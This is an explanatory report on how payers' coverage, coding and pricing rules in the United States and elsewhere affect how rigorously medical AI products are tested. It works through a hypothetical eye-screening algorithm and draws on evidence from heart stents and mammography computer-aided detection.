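# How payment incentives shape how rigorously AI systems are evaluated before use

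## How a medical AI product gets paid for, and what evidence each step requires

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that has learned from patients' data to do clinical work, such as spotting a tumour on a scan or judging who needs to see a specialist. Testing can range from an overnight run on a few thousand stored images to a years-long trial that compares patients whose doctors use the software with patients whose doctors do not. The law sets a minimum, but how much a developer tests beyond it depends heavily on whether the extra tests will bring in money. That money comes from payers, meaning the public insurers, private insurers and health systems that pay when a doctor or hospital uses the product.

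Payers have rules about what they pay for, how much they pay and what proof they want first. Medicine offers the best record for judging whether those rules determine which tests developers run, because medical payers have had to assess AI products one at a time and often publish their reasons. In the United States, the steps are easy to tell apart because different bodies control them. A developer with a finished algorithm needs permission to sell it, a billing code, a payer's agreement to cover it, and a price, and can have some of these without the others. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in December 2026 that AI tools still had no single standardised route to payment.

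### Three levels of evidence

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Patients often notice nothing until the damage is serious, and timely treatment can save their sight. Suppose a company builds an algorithm that analyzes a photograph of the back of the eye, taken in a family doctor's office, and reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist. Such products exist, but the numbers below are hypothetical.

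Technical validation tests whether the algorithm's output matches a reference answer on stored data. The company buys 2,000 photographs, half of them from patients with the disease, along with specialists' grades for each. The algorithm flags 900 of the 1,000 diseased eyes and clears 900 of the 1,000 healthy ones, so its sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears) are both 90 percent. The work takes a few weeks and doesn't require patients to be present.

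Clinical validation means testing whether the output is accurate on real patients in the setting where doctors will use the product. Now a nurse with an hour's training takes the picture, on a different camera, through a pupil that is too small, and some pictures come out too dark to read. Even if sensitivity and specificity survive all that, a flag means something different, because most people in a family doctor's waiting room do not have the disease. If *p* is the share of patients who have it, the chance that a flagged patient is really ill is

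sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

In the archive *p* was one half, and the formula gives 90 percent. In a clinic where one diabetic patient in ten has the disease, it gives 50 percent, because among 1,000 patients the algorithm flags 90 who are ill and 90 who are not. A company that has tested only on the archive can calculate that drop if it knows *p*, but it needs to test patients to learn how the nurse, the camera and small pupils affect sensitivity. If it runs the study in clinics and sensitivity and specificity both hold at 90 percent, the product has passed clinical validation.

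Clinical utility is evidence that using the product improves patients' care or health compared with not using it. The same algorithm can fail this test without becoming less accurate. Suppose 50 of the 90 ill patients it flags never get to the specialist, because the eye clinic is two bus rides away or nobody calls them, and 35 of the 40 who do go already had a yearly eye examination booked that would have found the disease. The algorithm has then changed the care of five people in a thousand. It has also sent 90 healthy people to the specialist, which lengthens the wait for everyone else. In a town where hardly anyone gets a yearly examination and the nurse books the specialist on the spot, the same software might bring 80 people to treatment in time.

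A product's utility depends on the surrounding care as well as on the algorithm, and measuring it requires comparing patients whose care used the product with similar patients whose care did not. A randomised trial is the most reliable comparison. A hospital can also compare its patients before and after it installs the software, which costs less but is less reliable because other things in a hospital change over the same months.

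Not all writers on payment use "clinical utility" this strictly. *To pay or not to pay for artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (Lobig, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) uses it to mean a tool's ability to influence decisions about care, and treats better patient outcomes as something further to prove. Employees of the pharmaceutical company Bayer and of a consultancy wrote the paper. The looser usage can mislead, because software may change a doctor's decision without making the patient better off.

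### Permission to sell

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, counts software with a medical purpose as a device even without hardware. Most devices that need the agency's permission get it through a procedure called 510(k). The developer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, meaning that it has the same intended use, is as safe and effective, and has no technological differences that raise a new kind of safety question. Developers of software that reads images usually show this by testing its accuracy against expert readers on stored images, which is technical validation. Some also run a study in which doctors read the same cases with and without the software.

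A product with nothing comparable on the market needs another route. If its risk is low or moderate, the developer can file a De Novo request with the FDA. When the agency grants one, it also sets the conditions that later products of the type must meet. For high-risk devices, the law requires "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, and developers usually submit trials in patients. The first eye-photograph algorithm would have taken the De Novo route. Because no doctor checks its results, the agency would have good reason to want clinical validation before allowing it in family practices.

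The developer of a diagnostic product does not ordinarily have to prove clinical utility on any of these routes. The regulator generally assumes that a correct reading is beneficial. FDA authorisation also does not determine whether a product will be paid for. The largest payer in the United States is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public insurer for Americans over 65 and some disabled people. In 2023 Lobig and colleagues reported that more than 200 radiology applications had FDA clearance. Over the preceding five years CMS had considered eight of them for separate payment and accepted six.

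The other products have to justify their cost by saving a hospital time or money. Some hospitals see such software as a cost they will never recover. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group whose work Bettelheim cites, says narrow payment rules have led health systems to favour AI for administrative tasks, where the financial return is more dependable.

### A billing code

American doctors and hospitals use codes to claim payment. For doctors' services and hospital outpatient care, they mostly use Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes, which the American Medical Association maintains through an editorial panel. CMS can add its own codes for outpatient claims. For inpatient care, hospitals use a separate set of codes based on the International Classification of Diseases.

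A new medical service can receive a permanent or a temporary CPT code. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* (Dogra, Silva and Rajpurkar, 2024) lists three criteria for a permanent code, called Category I: FDA approval, strength of evidence, and wide use of the service. A service that misses any of these may get a temporary Category III code as an emerging technology. The temporary code expires after five years unless the CPT panel renews it or replaces it with a permanent one. It usually has no national price, so each payer decides whether to pay and how much. The requirement for wide use is partly circular, because doctors are slow to adopt a service that nobody reliably pays for, and payers are most willing to pay for services that already have a permanent code.

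The evidence criterion refers to published studies, which for a diagnostic service can be studies of accuracy. At the end of 2024, Dogra and colleagues counted two machine-learning algorithms with permanent codes, plus six temporary codes. One permanent code, 92229, covers automated reading of retinal photographs at the point of care, which is what the algorithm in the example does. The other permanent code covers software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan.

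The panel also sorts AI by how much of the work it does. Assistive software marks something for the doctor to look at, augmentative software computes a new measurement, and autonomous software draws the conclusion itself. The eye algorithm is autonomous, which affects its price.

### Coverage

A code lets the doctor identify a service on a claim, but the payer must also have decided to cover that service. Medicare can pay only for things in a benefit category established by law. Hearing aids are the standard example of something outside these categories, and a stand-alone algorithm can be hard to fit into them because Congress designed them around doctors, hospital stays and equipment. Within a category, the law requires a service to be "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating illness or injury.

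Congress never defined that phrase, so its meaning depends on who applies it and how. CMS can issue a coverage decision that is binding nationwide. According to CMS's *National Coverage Determination Process & Timeline*, a request for one must name the benefit category, supply evidence, and explain the product's usefulness and benefit to Medicare patients, who are older and sicker than the volunteers in most studies. Staff then review the literature for validity, relevance to real health care settings, and size of effect. They may commission an outside assessment or consult a committee of independent experts. They generally publish a proposed decision within six months, or nine if outsiders are involved, allow 30 days for public comment, and must finish within 60 days after that. CMS puts the total at nine to twelve months from the day it formally opens the review. CMS may also cover a product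 only for patients in an approved study or while someone collects further data on them, an arrangement called coverage with evidence development.

In a review of this kind, a developer has to show something close to clinical utility, but few products go through one. More often the decision falls to the Medicare Administrative Contractors, private companies that process claims for a region and can write local coverage policies, so Medicare may pay for the eye algorithm in one state and refuse it in another. Where neither CMS nor the contractor has written a policy, the contractor pays or rejects claims as they arrive. Private insurers apply their own criteria, which Dogra and colleagues describe as often but not always in line with Medicare's. These criteria commonly include safety and efficacy, comparison with existing care, cost-effectiveness and use, whereas Medicare generally leaves cost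 out of the coverage decision.

### A price

Medicare pays the doctor or hospital, and they pay the developer. A hospital may buy software by annual subscription, by licence or per use, while Medicare pays the hospital under whichever payment system applies to the place of care.

| Setting | What Medicare pays | Extra payment open to a new AI product | Test for the extra payment |
|---|---|---|---|
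| Doctor's office | A fee for each coded service | A fee under the product's own code | "Reasonable and necessary" |
| Hospital outpatient clinic | A rate for a group of similar services | A place in a temporary "new technology" group | New, a distinct procedure, "reasonable and necessary" |
| Hospital inpatient stay | One sum for the whole stay | A temporary add-on payment | New, costly, and a "substantial clinical improvement" |

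Medicare sets doctors' fees by formula. Each service has relative value units for the doctor's work, practice expenses and malpractice insurance. A committee convened by the American Medical Association recommends the number of units, and CMS has historically accepted about 90 percent of its recommendations. CMS adds the three numbers, adjusts for region and multiplies by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) gives the 2027 factor for most doctors as $32.63, down from about $33.40 in 2026. A service worth 1.2 units would therefore bring in about $39 before the regional adjustment, about a dollar less than the year before.

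The formula's inputs measure the resources used, not how much the patient gains or how well the developer tested the product. An eye algorithm with a randomised trial behind it therefore earns the same fee as one with a modest accuracy study if they share a code. Software also fits the formula badly. An autonomous algorithm involves no work by the doctor, so that component is zero. The remaining component is practice expense, which the rules divide into costs tied to a particular patient's visit, such as a technician's time, and general costs, such as rent. A software fee is hard to place in either category, and Dogra and colleagues note that CMS has acknowledged that the method does not suit AI. A program that only assists the doctor may bring no fee, because payers can regard it as part of the work they already pay for.

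Medicare groups hospital outpatient services that are similar clinically and in cost, and pays one rate per group. A new service that fits none of these groups goes into a temporary one for two or three years while CMS gathers claims. The developer has to show that the service is new and distinct, but not that it is a substantial clinical improvement. Lobig and colleagues attribute the greater success of AI products on this route to the lack of that requirement. The evidence for the products Medicare accepted ranged from a randomised trial down to a study that mainly used 3D-printed models of the bile ducts.

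Setting prices here raises the same problem as setting doctors' fees. When CMS proposed a separate software category in July 2026, it reasoned that its existing payment groups suit services that consume materials, while an algorithm's value lies in proprietary code that costs little to run again (Auble, 2026, *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*). Medicare recognised such a category that November, but its administrators are still working out what the services are worth.

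Medicare pays a hospital a single amount for an inpatient stay, based mostly on diagnosis, treatment and severity. Because those rates lag behind real costs by two to three years, Congress and CMS created the new technology add-on payment, which a hospital can claim on top for up to three years. The add-on is 65 percent of the technology's cost or 65 percent of the amount by which the cost of the stay exceeds the ordinary payment, whichever is lower. If the software costs $1,000 per patient, the ordinary payment is $20,000 and the stay costs the hospital $20,600, the two figures are $650 and $390, so Medicare adds $390. It would add nothing if the stay cost less than $20,000. CMS estimates in its *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) that extra payments for new technologies of every kind will rise by about $779 million in fiscal 2027.

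Of the tests in this sequence, only "substantial clinical improvement", as CMS has applied it to AI, regularly leads developers to seek evidence about patients' outcomes. CMS turned down one stroke program partly because close agreement with expert readers did not establish an improvement for patients. In the terms of the eye example, CMS had evidence of clinical accuracy but wanted evidence of utility.

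### Paying by use, by bundle or by result

These systems rest on different models of payment, and the same eye algorithm would face a different buyer under each.

Under per-use payment, the clinic collects a fee every time it runs the algorithm, whatever the result. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), an industry analysis, reports that professional services in the United States are still mostly paid for this way, which encourages more visits and procedures. Payers worry that a separate fee for AI will likewise lead to overuse. Those who decide on the code, the coverage and the fee do most of the evaluating of evidence, and they do it once, before claims start to arrive.

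Under bundled payment, a provider receives one fixed sum for a stay or an episode of care and buys any tools it uses out of that sum. The inpatient system works this way when no add-on applies. If a clinic received a flat amount for each diabetic patient's care, it would have to pay for the algorithm itself, and its managers would have to judge whether the algorithm saved enough staff time or prevented enough expensive complications to justify the price. They may be better placed than a national agency to judge how it performs in their clinic. But they are also likely to care most about savings within the period the payment covers, and blindness from diabetes develops over years.

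Outcome-based payment depends wholly or partly on a measured result. A payer might pay for the eye algorithm only if more of a clinic's diabetic patients complete a specialist visit, or only if fewer lose vision. Completed visits can be counted quickly but are a weak measure of eyesight, while vision loss, the outcome that matters, takes years to measure. In November 2026, CMS released an eight-page roadmap that proposes outcome-based payments for AI in chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. It would do this partly through ACCESS, a pilot programme that pays digital health companies for certain kinds of chronic care and that the administration wants to extend to primary care.

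### Where the buyer is also the evaluator

Tax-funded health systems involve fewer organisations. England's National Health Service (NHS) pays for most care, and a public body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), assesses new products on its behalf. Lobig and colleagues describe a scheme that obliges local NHS payers to fund a technology if it has favourable NICE guidance, saves money within three years and costs the system no more than £20 million in any of its first three years. The scheme supplies no money of its own. Cost is part of the test from the start, whereas Medicare generally leaves it out of coverage decisions. Sweden's 21 regions raise taxes, run hospitals and buy equipment, so a region can try an eye algorithm in its own clinics before deciding whether to keep it. The region pays for the trial and keeps any savings. An American developer usually pays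 for the same trial itself, and most of the savings go to Medicare or another insurer.

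## How a payment rule changes what a developer spends on testing

Once the FDA has authorised a product, whether to go on and test its clinical utility becomes a business decision. The company compares what it expects to earn with a trial against what it expects to earn without one. The trial is worth running if

*p* × *G* > *C* + *D* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the trial succeeds, and *G* is the extra money a success brings in, compared with never having tested. *C* is the cost of the trial. *D* is the income the company gives up if the trial holds back sales, and *L* is the income it loses if the result is bad. The payer's rules largely set *G*, *D* and *L*, but the payer can do little about *p*, which depends on the product.

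Economists who study drug development use much the same comparison. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (2019) models a drug company at the end of phase II, the mid-sized trials that precede the large confirmatory trials of phase III. The company can stop and keep whatever the drug is worth to it, or pay for phase III and expect a return that depends on how persuasive the earlier results look. In the model, some of the costs and payoffs are known only to the company. Payers likewise write one rule for many developers without knowing any developer's true odds.

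### One trial under three payment rules

This example returns to the company with the eye-photograph algorithm, using invented figures. Clinics use the software 200,000 times a year, and the company earns $40 per use after running costs, or $8 million a year. It expects five years of sales before a better product appears. A trial comparing diabetic patients at clinics with and without the software would cost $10 million, take one year, and have a 60% chance of success.

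Suppose payers pay for any authorised product. Without a trial, the company earns $40 million. If it runs the trial while selling, it earns $8 million in the first year and another $32 million over the next four if the trial succeeds, but sales end if the trial fails. Its expected earnings are 8 + 0.6 × 32 − 10, or $17.2 million. *G* is zero because success only preserves earnings the company would have had without a trial, while *L* is $32 million. Testing therefore costs the company $22.8 million in expectation. Of that, $12.8 million comes from the risk that the trial shows the product does not help, so the company would turn the trial down even if someone else paid for it.

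Now suppose payers pay only for products with a positive trial. The company sells nothing in the first year. It expects to make 0.6 × 32 − 10, or $9.2 million, if it tests and nothing if it does not, so it tests. If the chance of success were 0.3 instead of 0.6, testing would lose $0.4 million on average, and the company would do better to drop the product.

Payers can also pay for two years and then stop unless a positive trial has appeared. The company collects $16 million in those two years whatever the trial's result, and a success brings it three more years of sales. A company that runs the trial can expect to earn 16 + 0.6 × 24 − 10, or $20.4 million, compared with $16 million if it skips the trial. If the payer doesn't enforce the deadline, skipping the trial earns $40 million again. A company would then lose payment only if it ran a trial and the trial failed.

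| Payment rule | Earnings without a trial | Earnings with a trial | Chance of success at which testing starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any authorised product | $40m | $17.2m | No chance is high enough |
| Only products with a positive trial | $0 | $9.2m | 31% |
| Two years, then only with a positive trial | $16m | $20.4m | 42% |
| The same, with the deadline not enforced | $40m | $20.4m | No chance is high enough |

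In the last column, a developer that gives its product a 35 percent chance of success would run the trial if payers insisted on proof first, but would skip it if they offered two years' payment, because it would get that money either way and the trial could win only the remaining three years' payment. For a company with better odds, the two-year rule makes testing more than twice as profitable, which could matter for products that nobody would otherwise build. But if the payer stopped paying for a failed product immediately, instead of at the two-year mark, testing would earn $17.2 million, only $1.2 million more than skipping the trial.

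### Trial costs, waiting and weak proof

Ten million dollars is a modest cost for a trial. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) cites estimates of about $48 million for the median pivotal drug trial, with the middle half costing between $20 million and $102 million, and $255 million for the average phase III trial. Drug trials are a rough guide to software trials at best. But if its trial cost $20 million, the eye company would not test even under the rule that pays only for proof, because it expects just $19.2 million from selling a proven product. Requiring a large trial for a product with a small market may mean that the developer neither runs the trial nor brings the product to market.

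Waiting costs money too. If a twelve-month Medicare coverage review followed the trial, the company's expected $9.2 million would fall to $4.4 million. CMS's *Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device Coverage Pathway* (2026) proposes a faster route, called RAPID, for certain devices that the FDA has designated as breakthroughs. According to ACR's *Section-by-Section Summary of CMS Notice with Comment Period* (2026), prepared for American radiologists, the developer would agree with both agencies, before its main trial starts, on health outcomes that matter to Medicare patients. If the trial showed improvement on them, CMS would publish a proposed coverage decision on the day of FDA authorisation and aim to finish within 60 or 90 days. With a two-month wait, the eye company would expect $8.4 million. RAPID would shorten the delay while still requiring proof, and one trial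 would serve both agencies. ACR warns that makers of imaging AI, for whom better diagnostic performance has often been enough, could find it hard to demonstrate clinical outcomes as RAPID would require.

A payer can also offer too much for too little proof. Any trial has some chance of passing a useless product by luck. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), drawing on work by Tetenov, puts the limit on that chance at the trial's cost divided by the profit from approval. Above that limit, companies can expect to profit from testing drugs they know to be worthless. For a $10 million trial with a one-in-twenty chance of a lucky pass, this happens once the profit from approval exceeds $200 million. Companies have many drugs they could test this way, since by one estimate they abandon 30,000 candidates for each one that reaches phase III.

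*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) lists several factors that this calculation leaves out. Companies seldom know that a drug is useless. The risk of lawsuits and lost reputation deters them, as does insurers' reluctance to pay generously when the evidence is marginal. Insurers therefore already do part of the regulator's work.

### When rivals can use the same evidence

Because similar products can share a billing code, a trial that persuades the CPT panel or a payer often lets the company's rivals get paid too. Suppose payers insist on proof, and rivals would take half the market after a successful trial by the eye company. The company should then expect to lose $0.4 million by running the trial (0.6 × $16 million − $10 million).

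A rival that waited would expect to earn $9.6 million from the same trial without spending anything. Each company would rather the other went first, so both may wait indefinitely. Economists call this free-riding, and it happens because the evidence is useful to everyone who sells a similar product, but the company that pays for it cannot charge the others. Together, the two companies could expect $9.2 million from the trial after its cost, or $4.6 million each if they split the cost.

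If the company that ran the trial then had the market to itself for a year, its expected $0.4 million loss would become a $2 million gain. When CMS was designing an earlier scheme for breakthrough devices, commenters suggested a year of exclusive coverage for the first product. CMS refused in its 2024 notice, saying exclusivity would complicate the scheme and could keep patients from the device that suited them best. The concern for patients is reasonable, but the refusal doesn't solve the first company's problem. CMS did say it would judge each follow-on device on its own merits, so later entrants might still have to produce some evidence, though perhaps less. It has since proposed to stop taking new candidates into that scheme while it sets up RAPID.

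Companies selling AI that measures plaque in the heart's arteries from a scan share a payment code, though it is not clear that any of them is free-riding on another's testing. In June 2024 Cleerly petitioned several Medicare contractors to cover its product, according to the trade news service BioWorld. Its competitor Heartflow later announced favourable decisions from five contractors, and Medicare set a single 2025 rate of $950 for the whole class of products. A permanent CPT code followed in January 2026. Heartflow credits the new code to growing use and strong clinical evidence. It describes its own product as the most clinically validated, citing 95 percent agreement with ultrasound taken inside the artery in a prospective international trial. That figure is evidence of accuracy, and these claims are the company's own. But if Heartflow did spend more on testing than its competitors,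 it did not receive a higher Medicare rate for doing so.

Makers of molecular diagnostics, laboratory tests that look for disease in genes and other molecules, met this problem before AI companies did. *Understanding the Economic Value of Molecular Diagnostic Tests* concludes from a set of case studies that payment for these tests may be too low to persuade manufacturers to fund large studies. Prices often bore no relation to a test's value, and the law gave little protection to the data a manufacturer had paid to collect. The two best counterexamples were Oncotype DX and MammaPrint, both used in breast cancer, and even for these, public research bodies were running further randomised trials. *Economic Incentives for Evidence Generation* recommends prices that reflect value and some form of intellectual property protection, such as a period in which rivals may not rely on the first company's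 data. *Sorry you asked?* argues that coverage, coding and payment rules may steer innovation in genetic tests more powerfully than patents do, because they affect revenue more directly. These are reasoned judgements from cases, and none of the papers measures how much more testing a higher price would have led to.

In 2011 the Medicare contractor Palmetto set up a programme that expected developers of molecular tests to show clinical utility before it would cover the tests, and several other contractors adopted it. *Establishing Clinical Utility for Diagnostic Tests* describes this demand and proposes meeting it through a randomised trial with virtual patients. Developers have an incentive to choose the cheapest study a payer will accept, so what the payer counts as proof matters as much as whether it requires proof.

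### Heart stents in Europe and the United States

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, measured how much difference a rule about evidence made in the market for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. The FDA required evidence that a new stent was safe and effective, which generally meant randomised trials with thousands of patients. In Europe, private certification bodies required evidence of safety and performance, for which a much smaller trial was usually enough. Grennan and Town obtained monthly prices and quantities from 2004 to 2013 for 372 American hospitals and 416 in five European countries, and collected the trial results by hand.

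Stent makers tested far more in the United States, where the regulator required it, than in Europe. About 86 percent of stents entering the American market had a published trial, compared with 20 percent of those entering Europe, and the median number of trial patients was 1,313 in the United States and 280 in Europe. But European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 for American doctors, and they got new ones about ten months sooner.

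The most informative comparison is between stents sold in Europe that were in American trials at the time and stents sold there that were not. Doctors' use of both groups was similarly variable at launch. Over the next two years, use of the stents in American trials grew and became less erratic, as would happen if doctors were learning from the results, while use of the other stents changed less. The difference in growth was 0.56 on a logarithmic scale with a standard error of 0.34, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Grennan and Town also rely on other evidence. Balloon catheters, which faced similar rules on both continents, did not show the pattern. In a fuller statistical model of their choices, doctors learned a measurable amount from trials and practically nothing from everyday use.

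CoStar, one of the stents in the data, is a real example of *L*. Small early studies were promising, and Johnson & Johnson bought the technology. The full American trial then found CoStar less effective than existing stents, and its European market share collapsed.

To estimate the best amount of testing, Grennan and Town assumed that a company starts an American trial when its expected lifetime profits exceed the trial's cost, which an industry survey put at $1.6 million a month. They could not solve the whole game between competing companies, so they calculated two extreme cases. In one, companies spend time but no money on extra trials. In the other, each company pays in full and expects all its rivals to enter anyway. In both cases the best policy was to require trials 16 or 17 months longer than Europe did, which would have raised the combined benefit to patients and producers by between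 3.9 and 6.3 percent. The American requirement was statistically indistinguishable from that optimum. Companies would not have run trials that long on their own, because longer trials often cost producers more than they gained.

Europe was also free-riding on American evidence, and a regulator, like a company, has less reason to pay for a trial that someone else is running. If the United States had dropped its extra testing, the benefit from stents in Europe would have fallen by an estimated 6.4 percent. Once Grennan and Town counted the information Europe was already getting for free, the gain from stricter European rules shrank to between 1.0 and 2.7 percent, and the lower figure was not distinguishable from zero.

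These results concern a regulator's rule, so applying them to payers requires an inference. Payers had already agreed to cover stents, and European hospitals generally bought them out of the payment for the procedure. A payer that refused to pay for untested stents would probably have had the same effect on companies, but Grennan and Town did not observe one doing so. Stents were tested for safety in both regions, so the estimates cover only the additional evidence of effectiveness. They also leave out products that stricter rules might have discouraged companies from inventing.

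The best amount of extra testing depends heavily on the assumptions. When companies pay for trials, doubling the cost cuts the extra trial length that is best for patients from 16 months to 9. If new stents had varied half as much in quality, hardly any extra testing would have been worthwhile. Rogers similarly argues in *Regulating the Innovators* that intensive review is less clearly worth its cost for lower-risk or mature products. Heart specialists are also a small group who follow trial results closely. A family doctor using an eye algorithm is unlikely to be as well informed, so a published trial might change that doctor's choices much less.

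### The facts in dispute

Writers on medical AI hold three main views about payment. Some want proof that patients benefit before payers pay, some want payers to pay early on condition that evidence follows, and some want payment to depend on results. All three groups can accept the arithmetic above, but they disagree about the facts that go into it.

If developers respond to payment as the eye company does, withholding it until there is proof will lead them to run trials, and paying without proof will lead to products nobody has properly tested. Supporters of requiring proof first saw the history of mammography software as an example of the latter. But where markets are small or rivals share the code, withholding payment may lead to fewer products without more testing.

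The case for paying early also depends on payers enforcing their deadlines, and they have let some pass. Under the rules CMS described in 2024, coverage with evidence development continues until the agency finishes a new review, so missing a deadline does not by itself end payment.

Paying for results requires someone to measure them reliably while the product is in ordinary use. In Grennan and Town's data on stents, doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use, and nobody systematically linked stents to patients' outcomes. If ordinary use had been as informative as a trial, the extra trials before sale would have been unnecessary, and the total benefit could have risen by as much as 18 percent.

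If a public body paid the $10 million for the trial, the eye company with a 0.3 chance of success under the proof-first rule would expect to earn $9.6 million instead of losing $0.4 million, and a shared code would no longer deter it. When a company pays for its own trial, it usually has a say in what the software is compared with and which outcomes count.

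## The case for proof of patient benefit before payment

The strictest of the three views is that a payer should not cover a product until someone has shown its clinical utility. Its supporters argue that once payers cover every authorised product, nobody with money at stake has a reason to find out whether it helps. Like the eye company, the developer already has sales that a trial can only put at risk. The clinic collects its fee whether or not patients benefit. An insurer could run the trial itself, but rival insurers would learn the result without paying for it.

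Supporters also argue that payers find it hard to stop paying for a product. By the time independent researchers know whether it helps patients, clinics have bought it and come to count on the fee, and ending coverage looks like taking care away from patients. The recent repeal of an easier route to Medicare's inpatient add-on payment was a move toward requiring proof before payment.

Supporters' main example is computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, objected that Americans were still paying for "a technology that provides no established benefits to women" 17 years after it came on the market.

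### How Medicare came to pay for CAD

CAD leaves the decision to the radiologist, who looks at each mark and judges whether the woman needs more tests. The programs of that period predated deep learning, so engineers chose by hand which features of the image to measure, and a machine-learning step classified the measurements. The FDA authorised the first product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in 1998. The early studies supporting CAD were mostly technical validation, measuring whether the software marked the cancers on a selected set of mammograms.

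For more than two years Medicare paid nothing extra for CAD, and few clinics bought it. In March 2001 R2 had about 200 systems in the United States and ten in Europe, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 lays plans to enter European mammography CAD market*. In the last hours of its 2000 session, Congress had passed a spending bill that required Medicare to pay $15 more when a clinic converted a film mammogram to digital form and analysed it with software, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*.

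The $15 applied only to mammograms taken between April and December 2001, after which CMS kept paying under an ordinary billing code. According to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003), the fee was between $17 and $18 in 2002 and rose to $19.13 in March 2003, with $3.31 for the radiologist's work and $15.82 for the technical side. At that rate, a clinic that screened 5,000 Medicare patients a year could collect about $96,000, most of it for owning and running the equipment.

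Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, led a study that linked cancer registries to Medicare claims for women aged 68 to 89. Radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) on 4.8 percent of these women's screening mammograms in 2001 and 26.9 percent in 2003, when it cost Medicare about $19.5 million. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010), a later analysis of Medicare claims, found that the share reached 74 percent in 2008.

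Fenton and his co-authors also explained why Congress acted, according to a news article on the study in Health Imaging's *AIM*. Manufacturers saw Medicare coverage as critical to early sales and lobbied for it. Women named breast cancer as a leading health worry, and members of Congress did not want to appear to be denying them an advance in screening. Congress had also closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so it had no independent body to ask about the evidence.

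### What researchers found in ordinary clinics

Fenton had already led an outcome study, published in 2007, of 43 mammography facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of them introduced CAD during that time. Their specificity then fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, or three more false alarms for every hundred women without cancer, and their biopsy rate rose by a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but the seven facilities screened only 156 women with cancer after the change, so chance could easily explain the rise. The facilities found almost the same number of cancers per thousand mammograms as before.

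Karla Kerlikowske, a physician and epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, pooled results from other studies and reached a slightly more favorable estimate. For every 100,000 women screened, CAD would lead to 50 more cancer diagnoses, 1,190 more false alarms and 80 biopsies of healthy women. Some payers might accept about 24 false alarms for each extra cancer found, if those cancers were dangerous.

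*Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection*, a study led by Fenton, covered 409,459 mammograms from 163,099 women aged 67 to 89. Women screened with computer-aided detection (CAD) were diagnosed more often with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. DCIS can become invasive, but in an older woman it often never causes harm, and finding and treating a harmless cancer is known as overdiagnosis. In CAD's favour, the women's invasive cancers tended to be at an earlier stage, though a 2011 study that Fenton also led had found no such difference. Using CAD on every Medicare screening mammogram would cost more than $67 million a year, adding about 7 percent to what Medicare already spent on mammography screening, according to The ASCO Post.

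Lehman and colleagues' study was larger and covered digital mammograms, which had largely replaced film by then. They used data from five regional registries that link women's mammograms to cancer diagnoses. The data covered 625,625 screening examinations of 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3,159 of the women within a year of screening. Some radiologists always used CAD and some never did, but 107 worked both ways, often because they practised at more than one site. Lehman and colleagues could therefore compare each of these radiologists' readings with and without CAD.

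| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, all radiologists | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity, the 107 who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, the 107 who read both ways | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Across all the radiologists, none of these differences was statistically significant. After adjustment for the women's age, race and other factors, the largest gain in sensitivity consistent with the data is about one percentage point, whereas CAD's strongest advocates had claimed that it raised sensitivity by 20 percent. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the result, so inexperience with it does not explain the finding. CAD did raise the number of DCIS cases found, from 0.9 to 1.2 per thousand, but not the number of invasive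 cancers.

The 107 radiologists missed significantly more cancers when they used CAD. Lehman and colleagues advised caution about that finding because it comes from a subgroup. These radiologists used CAD for a median of 93 percent of their mammograms, and the scans they read without it may have been unusual.

The study was observational, and the groups differed. About 83 percent of the mammograms read with CAD were from non-Hispanic white women, compared with 49 percent of those read without it. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they could not rule out that clinics used CAD more often on difficult cases. In an accompanying commentary, which Pillar reported for a health management magazine, Fenton suggested that digital images may have improved so much that any help from CAD no longer showed. But his 2007 study covered a period when clinics mostly used film, and it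 found no clear benefit either. The two studies are not fully independent, because both used data from the same federally funded group of registries.

The radiologists' workload helps explain why software that marked cancers well on test images did so little in clinics. Lehman and colleagues calculated that the 20 percent gain cited by advocates would mean one extra cancer found per thousand women, along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to act on the one correct mark and dismiss the rest. There was also a risk that radiologists would overlook cancers the software missed, since an earlier experiment had shown that they were less likely to call a visible abnormality suspicious if CAD had left it unmarked.

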